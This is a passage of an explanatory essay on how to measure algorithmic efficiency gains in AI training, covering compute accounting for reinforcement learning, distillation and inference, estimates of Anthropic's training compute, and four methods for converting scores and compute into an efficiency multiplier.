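A comparison of two models is less certain than either compute estimate alone, because both estimates can be wrong. If the errors are independent, the ratio of two "confident" estimates has a 90% range of about 4.7 times either way (3 to the power of √2). If efficiency ordinarily improves sixfold a year, that error equals about ten months of progress. For two "likely" estimates the range is about 26 times either way, so a single pair of models can reveal only an enormous jump.

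An analyst also must not use compute estimates that were inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch AI sometimes makes such estimates when nothing else is available, based on how much compute other models needed to score as well. If a developer trained a model with 1e25 FLOP, but its score would ordinarily need 6e25, this method would return 6e25. A would then come out as 1, hiding a sixfold efficiency gain. Epoch AI marks these estimates in its data and says to exclude them from any study of benchmarks and compute.

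### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Pretraining used to account for nearly all of a model's training compute, so analysts could ignore the rest. Reinforcement learning has changed this. After the release of GPT-5 in 2025, Transformer reported that post-training was becoming comparable in cost to pretraining.

RL needs a slightly different calculation, because the model first writes its attempts and then learns from them. Writing takes about 2 operations per parameter per token and learning takes about 6, so the total is 8 if the developer trains on everything the model wrote. Here is an invented pair of models, each with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of pretraining:

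- Last year's model wrote and learned from 2 trillion tokens during RL. Pretraining took 9e24 FLOP and RL took 1.6e24, for a total of 1.06e25.
- This year's model did ten times as much RL. Its pretraining again took 9e24 FLOP, but RL took 1.6e25, for a total of 2.5e25.

Training compute has grown 2.4-fold. An analyst who counts only pretraining sees no growth and credits the entire improvement to better algorithms, so the estimated efficiency gain is 2.4 times too large.

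Published data on RL compute are patchy. The Decoder reports that Nvidia used about 140,000 H100-hours, or roughly 1e23 FLOP, on the reasoning phase of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, while Microsoft used less than 1e20 FLOP on the same phase for Phi-4-reasoning. Part of this thousandfold gap may arise because some developers teach reasoning partly by having the model imitate worked solutions, and it isn't always clear whether a compute figure includes that stage. The chip-time method also tends to overestimate RL compute, because the model generates tokens one at a time, so the chips spend more time waiting on memory than in pretraining.

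Epoch AI's main compute figure covers pretraining, including that of any existing model the developer built on. Epoch AI records compute for fine-tuning, the later training of a pretrained model, in a separate column, so an analyst has to add the two. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that compute totals also rarely include the reward model, a separate model that grades attempts during RL.

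### Teacher models and synthetic data

A distilled "student" model such as DistilBERT benefits from the compute used to train its teacher. A model trained on synthetic text also benefits from the compute used to train the larger model that generated the text.

Suppose that a student takes 5e24 FLOP to train and gets a score that would take 5e25 with older methods. Its teacher took 1e26 FLOP to train. The teacher has 500 billion active parameters and wrote 500 billion tokens for the student, which took another 5e23 FLOP. The efficiency multiplier depends on how much of this the analyst counts:

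| Compute counted | Total FLOP | A |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 5e24 | 10 |
| The same, plus writing the synthetic data | 5.5e24 | 9.1 |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 1.06e26 | 0.47 |

The student looks ten times more efficient than the older methods if its compute total excludes the teacher's training, but less efficient than them if the total includes it. Writing the data took less compute than training the teacher, and hardly affects the comparison in this example.

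Neither counting all of the teacher's compute nor counting none of it is right for every purpose. If the company also sold access to the teacher, or used it to train nine more students, adding the full 1e26 FLOP to each student's total would count the same training run many times. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* leaves open whether a smaller model's total should include the compute for the larger model that generated its data. Epoch AI's database leaves the compute for Gemini 1.5 Flash blank and notes that the figure would implicitly include the compute for its teacher, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

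Whether to count the teacher's training compute depends on the question. A regulator estimating how little compute a company would need to copy a leading model should leave it out, if the company has access to the teacher's outputs. Someone looking for an algorithmic advance should mark distilled models separately and check whether the jump in efficiency remains without them. If only distilled models look efficient, the most likely explanation is that a better teacher became available.

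This matters most for companies with little compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways they can catch up, which are inventing better methods than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' models. The last of these, distillation, can raise A without any new or better algorithm, but it doesn't explain every large gap. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, from an online debate about algorithmic progress, compares three families of models from before distillation was common. Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, on a test of common-sense reasoning with about a tenth of the compute. The author could find no algorithm that obviously accounted for this, but grants that some of the still larger gains of Qwen and DeepSeek's R1 came from distillation or data labelling.

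### Experiments and failed runs

Most of the compute a company uses for research never goes into a released model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research.

For measuring efficiency, C should exclude the compute spent on experiments and abandoned runs. The aim is to measure how much compute a method needs once it is known, and a competitor who learns the method doesn't have to repeat the research. Recording research compute separately is still worthwhile, because a larger budget for experiments may be why A rose.

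### Compute used when answering

Inference takes about two FLOP per active parameter for every token the model generates. A model with 100 billion active parameters that generates 500 tokens uses about 1e14 FLOP. If it first generates 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 1e16 FLOP, a hundred times as much.

Before reasoning models, inference compute made little difference to comparisons. Models answered immediately or after a short explanation, so compute per question varied far less than training compute, and it was reasonable to divide the score by training compute alone. This no longer works for reasoning models, because the same trained model can get very different scores depending on how much compute it uses to answer. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, a hundredfold increase in inference compute can raise a model's score from roughly 20% to 80% with no additional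 training.

On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI found that models above 1e24 FLOP gained around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute. If a developer raises a model's score from 40% to 64% by letting it think for longer, the gain is about the same as from a hundredfold increase in training compute. An analyst who looks only at training compute would wrongly report a hundredfold improvement in efficiency.

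One remedy is to give every model the same inference budget. The budget should be measured in FLOP, since a large model uses more compute per token than a small one, and should count every attempt if the test software samples several answers and picks the best. But a single tight budget can hide a real advance, such as training a model to make good use of 50,000 tokens of reasoning. An older model might gain very little from the same 50,000 tokens. It is better to test each model at several budgets and publish the inference compute with each score. If the new model is ahead at every budget, longer reasoning doesn't explain its lead.

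Published comparisons often test models under different conditions. In figures Anthropic released in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's internal capability index and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. As 机器之心 notes, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the configurations available to the public. Some or all of the three-point lead could come from this difference.

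### When the developer keeps the figure secret

Most of the leading companies treat training compute as a trade secret, and outsiders who estimate it by extrapolating earlier trends can be far off. Each numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Continuing that trend would have put GPT-5 at about 1e27 FLOP, but according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer also found outside estimates of one xAI training run that differed tenfold, at 1e26 and 1e27 FLOP.

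Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, scored well above the company's earlier trend. Greenblatt (2026), in *My picture of the present in AI*, speculated that training it took around 1e27 FLOP, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, and later lowered the guess to perhaps 5e26. A commenter defended the higher figure by assuming that Anthropic devoted 300 megawatts of its data centres to the run, enough for about 200,000 H100s or an equivalent number of Amazon's chips. With 8-bit numbers, these could perform 4e20 operations per second, which gives about 1.3e27 FLOP over three months at 40% utilisation.

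The arithmetic is correct, but nobody outside Anthropic knew whether the company had given that many chips to one run for that long. If Anthropic trained in a 16-bit format, the total halves. A company's overall supply is also a poor guide to the compute used in any single run, as OpenAI's spending in 2024 shows. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that training, research and free users together accounted for 73% of it. Comments by Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, also weighed against the higher guess. He had told Transformer in 2025 that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, and he didn't expect a new one before 2027.

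Anthropic broke with the usual secrecy in December 2026, when McCandlish said that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 1e26 FLOP of training compute. McCandlish added that many had used considerably less, and that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. IT之家 reports that McCandlish admitted the disclosure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish confirmed on Twitter that the figure includes RL and other post-training. Kaplan's article of the same day made the same claim. According to 机器之心, Kaplan explained that algorithms have improved so quickly that the compute of a single run is now a much worse indicator of a model's capabilities than its pretraining loss.

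McCandlish's statement doesn't establish that Mythos Preview took under 1e26 FLOP, or that Greenblatt was wrong by a factor of five or ten. It covers most, but not all, of the Claude models released in 2026, and McCandlish didn't list them. It doesn't cover the stronger models that Anthropic had built but not released. Anthropic had also withheld Mythos Preview from the general public, so it isn't clear that this model counts as "released". McCandlish did say that some models under the limit had advanced the frontier, but those could be Claude Opus models.

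Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, reads it the same way. Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably used more than 1e26 FLOP, and perhaps Opus 5.5 did as well, while the Opus 4 models and possibly Opus 5 used less. Nesov also suggests that one of the Opus models may have learned partly from a Mythos model. If so, the Opus model's training compute could be below 1e26 FLOP only because the figure excludes the compute used to train the Mythos model.

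Nesov had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3e26 FLOP, and the revision shows how quickly modest changes add up. The old guess assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of training text per parameter. The new one assumes 450 billion and 60:

6 × 6.5e11 × (120 × 6.5e11) = 3.0e26 FLOP

6 × 4.5e11 × (60 × 4.5e11) = 7.3e25 FLOP

The number of parameters affects training compute twice, because a larger model is also trained on more text. A model about 30% smaller, trained on half as much text per parameter, therefore needs a quarter of the compute.

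For Mythos Preview, the uncertainty about training compute is large enough to change the conclusion. Suppose older methods would have needed 3e27 FLOP to reach its score (an invented figure). If Anthropic used 1e27 FLOP, A is 3, which would be unremarkable for a year's progress. If Anthropic used 1e26, A is 30. An analyst who assumed 1e27 when the true figure was 1e26 would miss a tenfold gain in efficiency, while one who misread McCandlish's statement and assumed 1e26 when the true figure was 1e27 would report a tenfold gain that hadn't happened.

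An error that affects every model equally is less harmful because it cancels out when models are compared. Outsiders seem to have overestimated Anthropic's compute for some time. In March 2025, Willison (2025) carried a correction to an article about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had told the article's author that the model was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At the prices Epoch AI assumed for Mistral Large, that would buy between 1e25 and 3e25 FLOP.

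But outsiders may not have overestimated every model's compute equally. If Nesov is right about the Opus 4 models and Greenblatt's lower guess for Mythos Preview is also right, they overestimated the older models but not the newer one. Compute then rose almost sevenfold between them, from 7.3e25 to 5e26, rather than 1.7-fold, from 3e26 to 5e26. If the improvement in scores was worth a twentyfold increase in effective compute (another invented figure), the share attributable to better algorithms falls from twelvefold to threefold. So lower compute estimates for most Claude models could make the jump at Mythos Preview look less like an algorithmic advance, even though they make Anthropic's methods in general look more efficient.

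## Converting scores and compute into an efficiency multiplier

To calculate a model's efficiency multiplier A from its score and training compute, an analyst usually needs a reference curve, which shows how performance rises with compute when the methods stay the same. Researchers estimate A in four main ways, which differ mostly in where the reference curve comes from.

### From surplus points to a multiplier

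Suppose the reference curve rises by b points for every tenfold increase in compute, and a new model scores r points above the curve at its own level of compute. Climbing r points along the old curve takes r/b tenfold increases, so

A = 10^(r/b)

Epoch AI's slope for GPQA Diamond is about 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute, so a model 6 points above the line has an efficiency multiplier of A = 10^(6/12), or about 3.2.

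The slope b is in the exponent, so a modest error in it changes the answer a lot:

| Points per tenfold increase (b) | A for a 6-point surplus | A for a 12-point surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 100 |
| 9 | 4.6 | 22 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 5.6 |

A slope of 9 is plausible for this benchmark. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 3.1 405B scored 51%, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 45% with 4.8 times less training compute, which is a gain of about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. But Epoch AI lists a standard deviation of about 3 points for each score, so this pair alone is also compatible with a slope of 3 or 15.

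The 12-point figure may also be too high because it comes from models that different companies released at different times, and later models tend to have both more compute and better methods. The slope of a line fitted to all of them therefore includes some of the gain from better methods, which makes b too large and A too small. Fitting only models from one family, trained with the same methods and data, reduces this bias, but few such families have published compute figures.

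A reference curve based on a single model is even less reliable. DBRX, from March 2024, scored 30% with 2.6e24 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V2, released six weeks later, scored 42% with 1.0e24. With a slope of 12, DBRX's methods would have needed 2.6e25 FLOP to reach 42%, so DeepSeek-V2 has A = 26. This gap reflects DBRX's weak score on this test more than progress over those six weeks.

### Finding the least compute that reaches a fixed score

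The simplest of the four methods avoids the reference curve altogether. The analyst chooses a score and finds the least compute that any model had needed to reach it by each date t:

A(t) = compute of the first model to reach the score / least compute needed by date t

Hernandez and Brown (2020) used this method for OpenAI's comparison with AlexNet in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their threshold was 79.1% "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, which means the right label had to be among a model's five best guesses for 79.1% of the images. For most of the later designs, they trained a public version themselves and calculated the training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in the dataset and the number of passes through it. They counted only the passes a design needed to match AlexNet, even if further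 training would have made it much more accurate.

OpenAI published the successive records:

| Design | Year | Compute (teraflop/s-days) | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 0.71 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 0.28 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 0.15 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 0.12 | 25 |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 0.069 | 44 |

The required compute halved about every 16 months, so A grew roughly 1.7-fold a year. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet, and each pass took half as many operations.

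These numbers depend on choices that have little to do with algorithms. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. They also found that smoothing the learning-rate schedule, which controls how much each training step changes the model, often raised a later design's measured efficiency two- to fourfold but made no meaningful difference to its final accuracy.

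The rate also varies by task. In translation, a Transformer needed 61 times less compute to match the quality of a system from three years earlier.

The fixed-score method's main weakness for detecting a jump is that it measures only catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some earlier model already had. It misses frontier progress, the efficiency gains that allow the best models to do something for the first time. AlexNet was a big advance over earlier image-recognition systems, but the series starts with AlexNet at A = 1, so its own gain isn't counted. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to match AlphaGo at the board game Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. The method would miss that gain too.

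The method is also hard to apply to language models, because few of them have exactly the same score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried it with bands of capability 0.3 units wide on its index. Within each band, the researchers fitted a line through the first model and every later one that used less compute than all its predecessors. The annual fall in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. The estimates vary this much partly because the bands are wide. By the paper's estimate of how capability rises with compute, a model at the top of a band needs about six times as much compute as one at the bottom, so the lower model can look six times as efficient even if both used the same methods. Narrower bands would reduce this error, but most would contain too few models to fit a line.

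### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

The second method uses the scaling law itself, with a floor E for the loss and effective compute AC in place of C:

L = E + k(AC)^(−a)

The constants k and a describe the older methods' curve. Solving for the multiplier gives

A = (1/C) × ((L − E)/k)^(−1/a)

The unknown floor can change A considerably. Suppose an older method reached a loss of 0.84 with 1e24 FLOP and 0.80 with 1e25, and a new method reaches 0.76 with 1e25. A is about 11 if the floor is 0, about 12 if it is 0.30, and about 33 if it is 0.70. The assumed floor therefore matters mainly when the models' losses are close to it.

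To estimate a yearly rate, researchers assume that A grows exponentially with time and fit the growth rate together with the other constants. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for models published from 2012 to 2023. They allowed parameters and training data to become more effective at different rates:

L = E + p/(N × e^(gt))^α + q/(T × e^(ht))^β

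As before, N is the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens, while t is the time in years since a reference date. The rates g and h describe how quickly better methods make parameters and data more effective, and p, q, α and β are further fitted constants. Training compute is proportional to N × T, so effective compute per unit of actual compute grows at the combined rate g + h, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every

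ln 2 / (g + h) years

If g were 0.4 and h were 0.6, for instance, the halving time would be 0.69 years, or about eight months.

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text. About 231 had the necessary information on size, data and date, and they used at most three from any one paper. They tried around 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. Most versions had no floor because the data were too poor to estimate one. The required compute halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, and adding a floor made little difference to this estimate. A therefore grew about 2.8-fold a year, with an interval of about 1.5-fold to 64-fold. These figures cover pretraining only.

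The formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this assumption can distort the result. Companies decide how much data and compute to use after learning how good their methods are, perhaps from small experiments. A company with excellent methods may manage with less data than its rivals. Data then look less useful than they are, and the fit attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the companies with the best methods instead use the most data, the fit attributes too little of the improvement to the passage of time.

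Whitfill simulated both cases using the original study's dataset sizes and dates, with a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. The exact figures depend on how much quality varies between companies, which Whitfill had to assume.

There is also some evidence of bias. Controlled experiments put β, the exponent for data, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated it at around 0.04. The rate of progress in using data is inversely proportional to β, so Whitfill roughly calculates that the study overstated this rate about ninefold. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, growth of 2.8-fold a year would shrink to about 12% a year. Whitfill stresses that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their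 dataset. Even so, Anson Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that the criticism was potentially devastating.

The time term has another drawback for detecting a jump, because it assumes that progress is smooth. A sudden advance would appear as a group of new models with lower losses than the fitted trend predicts, not as a step in the trend itself, so the analyst has to calculate A for each model and compare it with the trend.

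### Comparing a capability index with training compute

The third method replaces loss with a capability index, so it can include gains from post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that a model's index score S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its compute:

S = k ln C + q

The slope k describes how much compute helps, and q stands for the quality of the methods and data. Better methods raise q without changing k. If q rises by Δq, the multiplier is

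A = e^(Δq/k)

This is the surplus-points formula with natural logarithms, so k is the gain from multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) instead of by ten.

The researchers first estimated k from three families of Meta's models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. Within a family, the methods and data are about the same, so differences in score should come mainly from compute. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated q for other models by subtracting k ln C from each score. Among models that were the most capable when released, excluding those known to be distilled, q rose by 0.297 a year. This gives an efficiency multiplier of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so reaching a given capability took about a sixth as much compute each year as the year before.

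Almost all the uncertainty comes from the slope. Depending on the family, the estimate ranges from 1-fold to 50-fold a year. The paper also tried to estimate the slope from all models with known compute, and those results disagree too:

| Source of the slope | k | Annual gain in efficiency (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7–50) |
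| All models, ignoring release date | 0.22 | 2.7-fold (1.1–6.5) |
| All models, with date as a second variable | About 0.12 (implied) | 20-fold (7–40) |

A regression that ignores release dates credits compute with some of the improvement that came from better methods, as with the 12-point slope on GPQA Diamond. This is hard to correct by adding the date to the regression, because compute and methods improved over the same years, so the data contain little information about which did more. The researchers therefore preferred to take the slope from model families, although three families of Meta's models are a narrow basis for a claim about every developer. They were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 slope in particular but had no strong reason to leave it out.

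The estimate also depends on which models the researchers track. The sixfold figure comes from tracking the most capable models. When they tracked the models with the highest q, the central estimate rose to about ninefold. A model with the highest q may be small and far less capable than the best models, so tracking q can detect an efficient new method before anyone uses it in a large training run.

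Uncertainty about k affects the estimated size of A more than the conclusion about whether progress has sped up. Suppose that compute stays constant and the index rises by 0.3 in one year and 0.6 in the next. With k = 0.20, efficiency improves 4.5-fold and then 20-fold. With k = 0.12, it improves 12-fold and then 148-fold. Either way, efficiency doubles twice as often in the second year as in the first. But if compute also grew between the two years, an error in k could create a false speed-up or hide a real one, because k determines how much of the rise the analyst attributes to compute.

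The same calculation works with other measures of finished models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies it to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. The growth of A is the growth in compute that would explain the longer horizon, divided by the actual growth in compute. Suppose horizons grow eightfold in a year while compute grows threefold. If horizons normally grow in proportion to compute, A has grown by a factor of 8/3, or about 2.7. The paper estimated the effect of compute on horizons from only two model families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and warns against assuming that the estimate holds for other developers.

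### Retraining with the old and new methods

The first three methods rely mainly on models that companies built for their own purposes. In controlled retraining, a researcher trains models with an old recipe and a new one, each at several levels of compute, and compares the two curves of performance against compute. The researcher keeps everything else the same, including the test data.

AI companies do this routinely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a "scaling ladder" of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. Reflection used it to decide which changes to include in its Beam model, which has 23.4 billion. The company fitted a scaling law to the existing recipe, trained models with a proposed change and calculated A with the formula for loss. It accepted a change only if A was reliably above 1 across the ladder and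 the change did no harm elsewhere. Reflection couldn't trust a change in A of less than 5%, because results vary randomly between training runs. An outsider comparing two models may be wrong by a factor of four or more because of the compute estimates alone.

The biggest advantage of retraining is that it shows what caused the gain. The researcher decides how much compute each recipe gets, so a company's skill can't influence the comparison in the way Whitfill criticises. The researcher can also change one component at a time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* did this and then tested the changes together, because separate gains don't always multiply. The combined gain was 7.9-fold, whereas the product of the individual gains was 21.7-fold.

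For a fair comparison, both recipes need equally thorough tuning. Otherwise, the new one may do better only because its developers spent more time on it. The small runs also have to resemble the large run they are meant to predict. Beam's training went through its code data 2.3 times on average, but a small model needs so few tokens that it would not repeat any text. A change that works only with fresh text could then look good in the small runs and fail in the full run. To prevent this, Reflection shrank the dataset for each small run so that the model repeated it about as often as Beam would.

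The way researchers join the measured points can also bias A. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) connects neighbouring points with straight lines on a graph of loss against the logarithm of compute. *LeRoPE* (2026) does the same but warns that this exaggerates the gain when the points are far apart. The true curve flattens as compute grows, so it runs below a straight line between two measured points, and the line makes the old method look worse than it is. Suppose that the avoidable loss falls 10% with every tenfold increase in compute, and a researcher measures the old method only at 1e20 and 1e22 FLOP. For a new model that matches the old method at 1e21 FLOP, the straight line gives A = 1.13 when the true value is 1.

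That error is as large as some real improvements. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) measured multipliers of 1.13 to 1.29 for a new architecture at four scales, with no trend. The paper also explains when a single value of A is enough. If two recipes have the same floor E and the same exponent a, and differ only in k, then

A = (k_old / k_new)^(1/a)

and compute drops out of the formula. If the exponents differ, A changes with scale, and results from small models don't carry over directly. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that some changes do improve the exponent, including one in which developers enlarge the model partway through training. A ladder with several rungs can reveal this, while a test at a single size can't.

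Cost is the main obstacle for outsiders. To confirm directly that a model trained with 1e25 FLOP has A = 6, a researcher would have to use the old recipe to train a model with 6e25 FLOP. At the prices Epoch AI assumed for Mistral Large, that run would cost about 110 million euros. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an academic paper, trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. Reflection found little useful signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters, although it was looking for much smaller effects than the change from LSTMs to Transformers.

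Outsiders need both the money and the new recipe to run the experiment. If a company keeps a major advance secret, they have to rely on the other methods until the company publishes the recipe or shares its ladder results, or until someone else discovers the same technique.

### How far the old curve can be extended

A new frontier model usually scores higher than any model trained with the old methods. To estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach that score, the analyst has to extend the reference curve beyond the data. Estimates for the models most likely to reveal a major advance therefore depend on extrapolation.

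Extending the curve a short way is often reasonable. Reflection fitted its scaling law to smaller models and found that Beam performed as predicted, although Beam took about 15 times as much compute as the largest of them (assuming the same amount of text per parameter). However, this result comes from one company using one recipe, and it measures performance by loss. If the old and new models had similar compute, the curve has to be extended only threefold when A is 3, but when A is 1,000 the estimate depends on how the old methods would perform at a scale that perhaps nobody has tried.

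Extending a line on a single benchmark is much riskier. Below 1e24 FLOP, most models in Epoch AI's data do little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, so the 12-point slope doesn't apply there. The line must also flatten as scores approach 100%. Suppose a new model scores 90% with 1e26 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% with 3.8e25 FLOP. If the slope stays at 12 from there, the old methods would have needed 6.8e28 FLOP to reach 90%, so A is about 680. If the slope halves above 75%, A is about 12,000, and neither number is a useful estimate. An index reduces this problem because its scale has no upper limit, though its highest scores are the least reliable.

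Scaling curves with different slopes cause a further problem, because growth in A then depends on which old method the analyst chooses as the reference. If a company makes no improvements and trains the same Transformer with more compute each year, A stays at 1 when the reference is an earlier Transformer of the same design, but rises every year when the reference is an LSTM, whose curve is less steep. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows that progress can look exponential against one reference and non-existent against another. A recent method is a better reference for detecting a new advance, and it also shortens the extrapolation.

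Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, multiplying A by C would overstate what further algorithmic improvements could achieve with fixed compute.

Ho and colleagues urge similar caution about their own results. Their trend implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Many recent techniques may do little for a very small model, so the trend doesn't mean someone could match a large model from 2014 with 22,000 times less compute.

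An analyst may be able to avoid extrapolating if the developer also releases a smaller model built with the new methods. The analyst can look for an old model with the same score and compare the two models' training compute. Both models are then within the range of the data. But developers often distil their smaller models from larger ones, which would make the new methods look too efficient. If the new methods work best at large scale, the small model would instead understate the gain.

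### Capability density

Capability density is a related measure that divides by a model's size instead of its training compute. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define it as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Its density is this count divided by its actual parameter count. If a model with 2 billion parameters scores the same as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 3.

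The researchers built the reference curve by training small models with 5 million to 800 million parameters. These were too weak to score meaningfully on most benchmarks, so the researchers first used them to predict loss from size, then added existing open models to predict benchmark scores from loss. They set the reference model's training data at 1 trillion tokens. Across 29 open models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, a pattern they call the densing law.

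This rate isn't comparable with the growth of A, because a developer can raise density by training a small model for longer. Here is an invented pair of models with the same score:

- The older model has 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took 8.4e22 FLOP.
- The newer one has 3.5 billion parameters and trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took 1.7e23 FLOP.

The newer model has twice the density but needed twice as much training compute, so its A relative to the older model is only 0.5. Developers may still prefer it, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) reports separate multipliers for training compute and for the operations a model needs per token.

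Density also depends heavily on the test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) measured factual knowledge in 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, newer models were no more accurate than older ones, whereas the densing law predicts a rise of about 15 percentage points a year. The paper accepts that density has increased on reasoning benchmarks and concludes that newer models use their parameters more efficiently for reasoning but not for storing facts.

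A sudden rise in density can still be a useful clue, particularly when a developer publishes a model's size but not its training data. Before counting it as a gain in training efficiency, the analyst has to check that the developer didn't simply train a smaller model on more text.

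## Setting the ordinary rate of improvement

An efficiency gain counts as a jump only if it clearly exceeds the baseline rate, which is how much the efficiency multiplier A grows in an ordinary year. Published baselines range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year, mostly because they measure different things.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated about threefold a year from the prices of running AI models, in *The Price of Progress*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The highest figure is from Scher's 2025 LessWrong post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. The table compares these figures with the estimates from loss and from a capability index, and with Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter.

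| Source | Gain per year | What it measures | Models and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | Training compute needed for a given pretraining loss | Language models, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | About 3-fold | Price of getting a given benchmark score, adjusted for cheaper hardware | Open models, April 2024 to November 2025 |
| Amodei | About 4-fold | Cost of training to a given capability, apparently including gains from hardware | A guess about the industry in early 2025 |
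| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 6-fold | Training compute needed for a given index score | Record-setting models since 2023, without known distilled ones |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI | About 10-fold (80% range 2 to 50) | All training compute, including post-training | A best guess from the published estimates |
| Scher | 16-fold or 57-fold | Least training compute that has reached a given benchmark score | Models from 2023–2025, including distilled ones |

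### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Some of these figures measure catch-up progress, where existing capabilities take less compute to reach, and others measure frontier progress, where better methods help the best models do something new.

Catch-up progress can easily be faster. Once one company has reached a level of capability, others know it is possible, can copy whatever the company published, and may be able to train on its model's outputs. Many more developers can also afford to compete at that level, and only the most efficient of them sets the record.

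*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measured both kinds of progress in one dataset of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, came from training compute, the release period and the developer. The effect of the release period represents improvements that developers shared. Between the first and last of three periods, these improvements raised scores as much as a 7.5-fold increase in training compute would have. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5-fold a year.

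To measure catch-up progress, Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest training run that reached 15% on the test, after correcting for guessing. Among ten major developers, the compute required fell 50-fold. When they included small developers, it fell about 8,000-fold. The data extend at most two and a quarter years past the first model to reach 15%, so these are yearly rates of at least 6-fold and 54-fold. One benchmark and one set of models can therefore produce nearly the whole range of published baselines.

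Nvidia's Minitron 4B holds the record among the major developers, at about 2.5e21 FLOP. That is enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens, which suggests that Nvidia started from an existing larger model. If so, part of the 50-fold saving comes from not counting the compute used to train that larger model.

A yearly average also does not show when the progress happened. In the regression, the whole 7.5-fold shared gain appears between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third. The margins of error allow for some later progress, and the study excluded reasoning models, which arrived in the third period. Still, a baseline from the first half of these data would be much steeper than one from the second half, which would be nearly flat.

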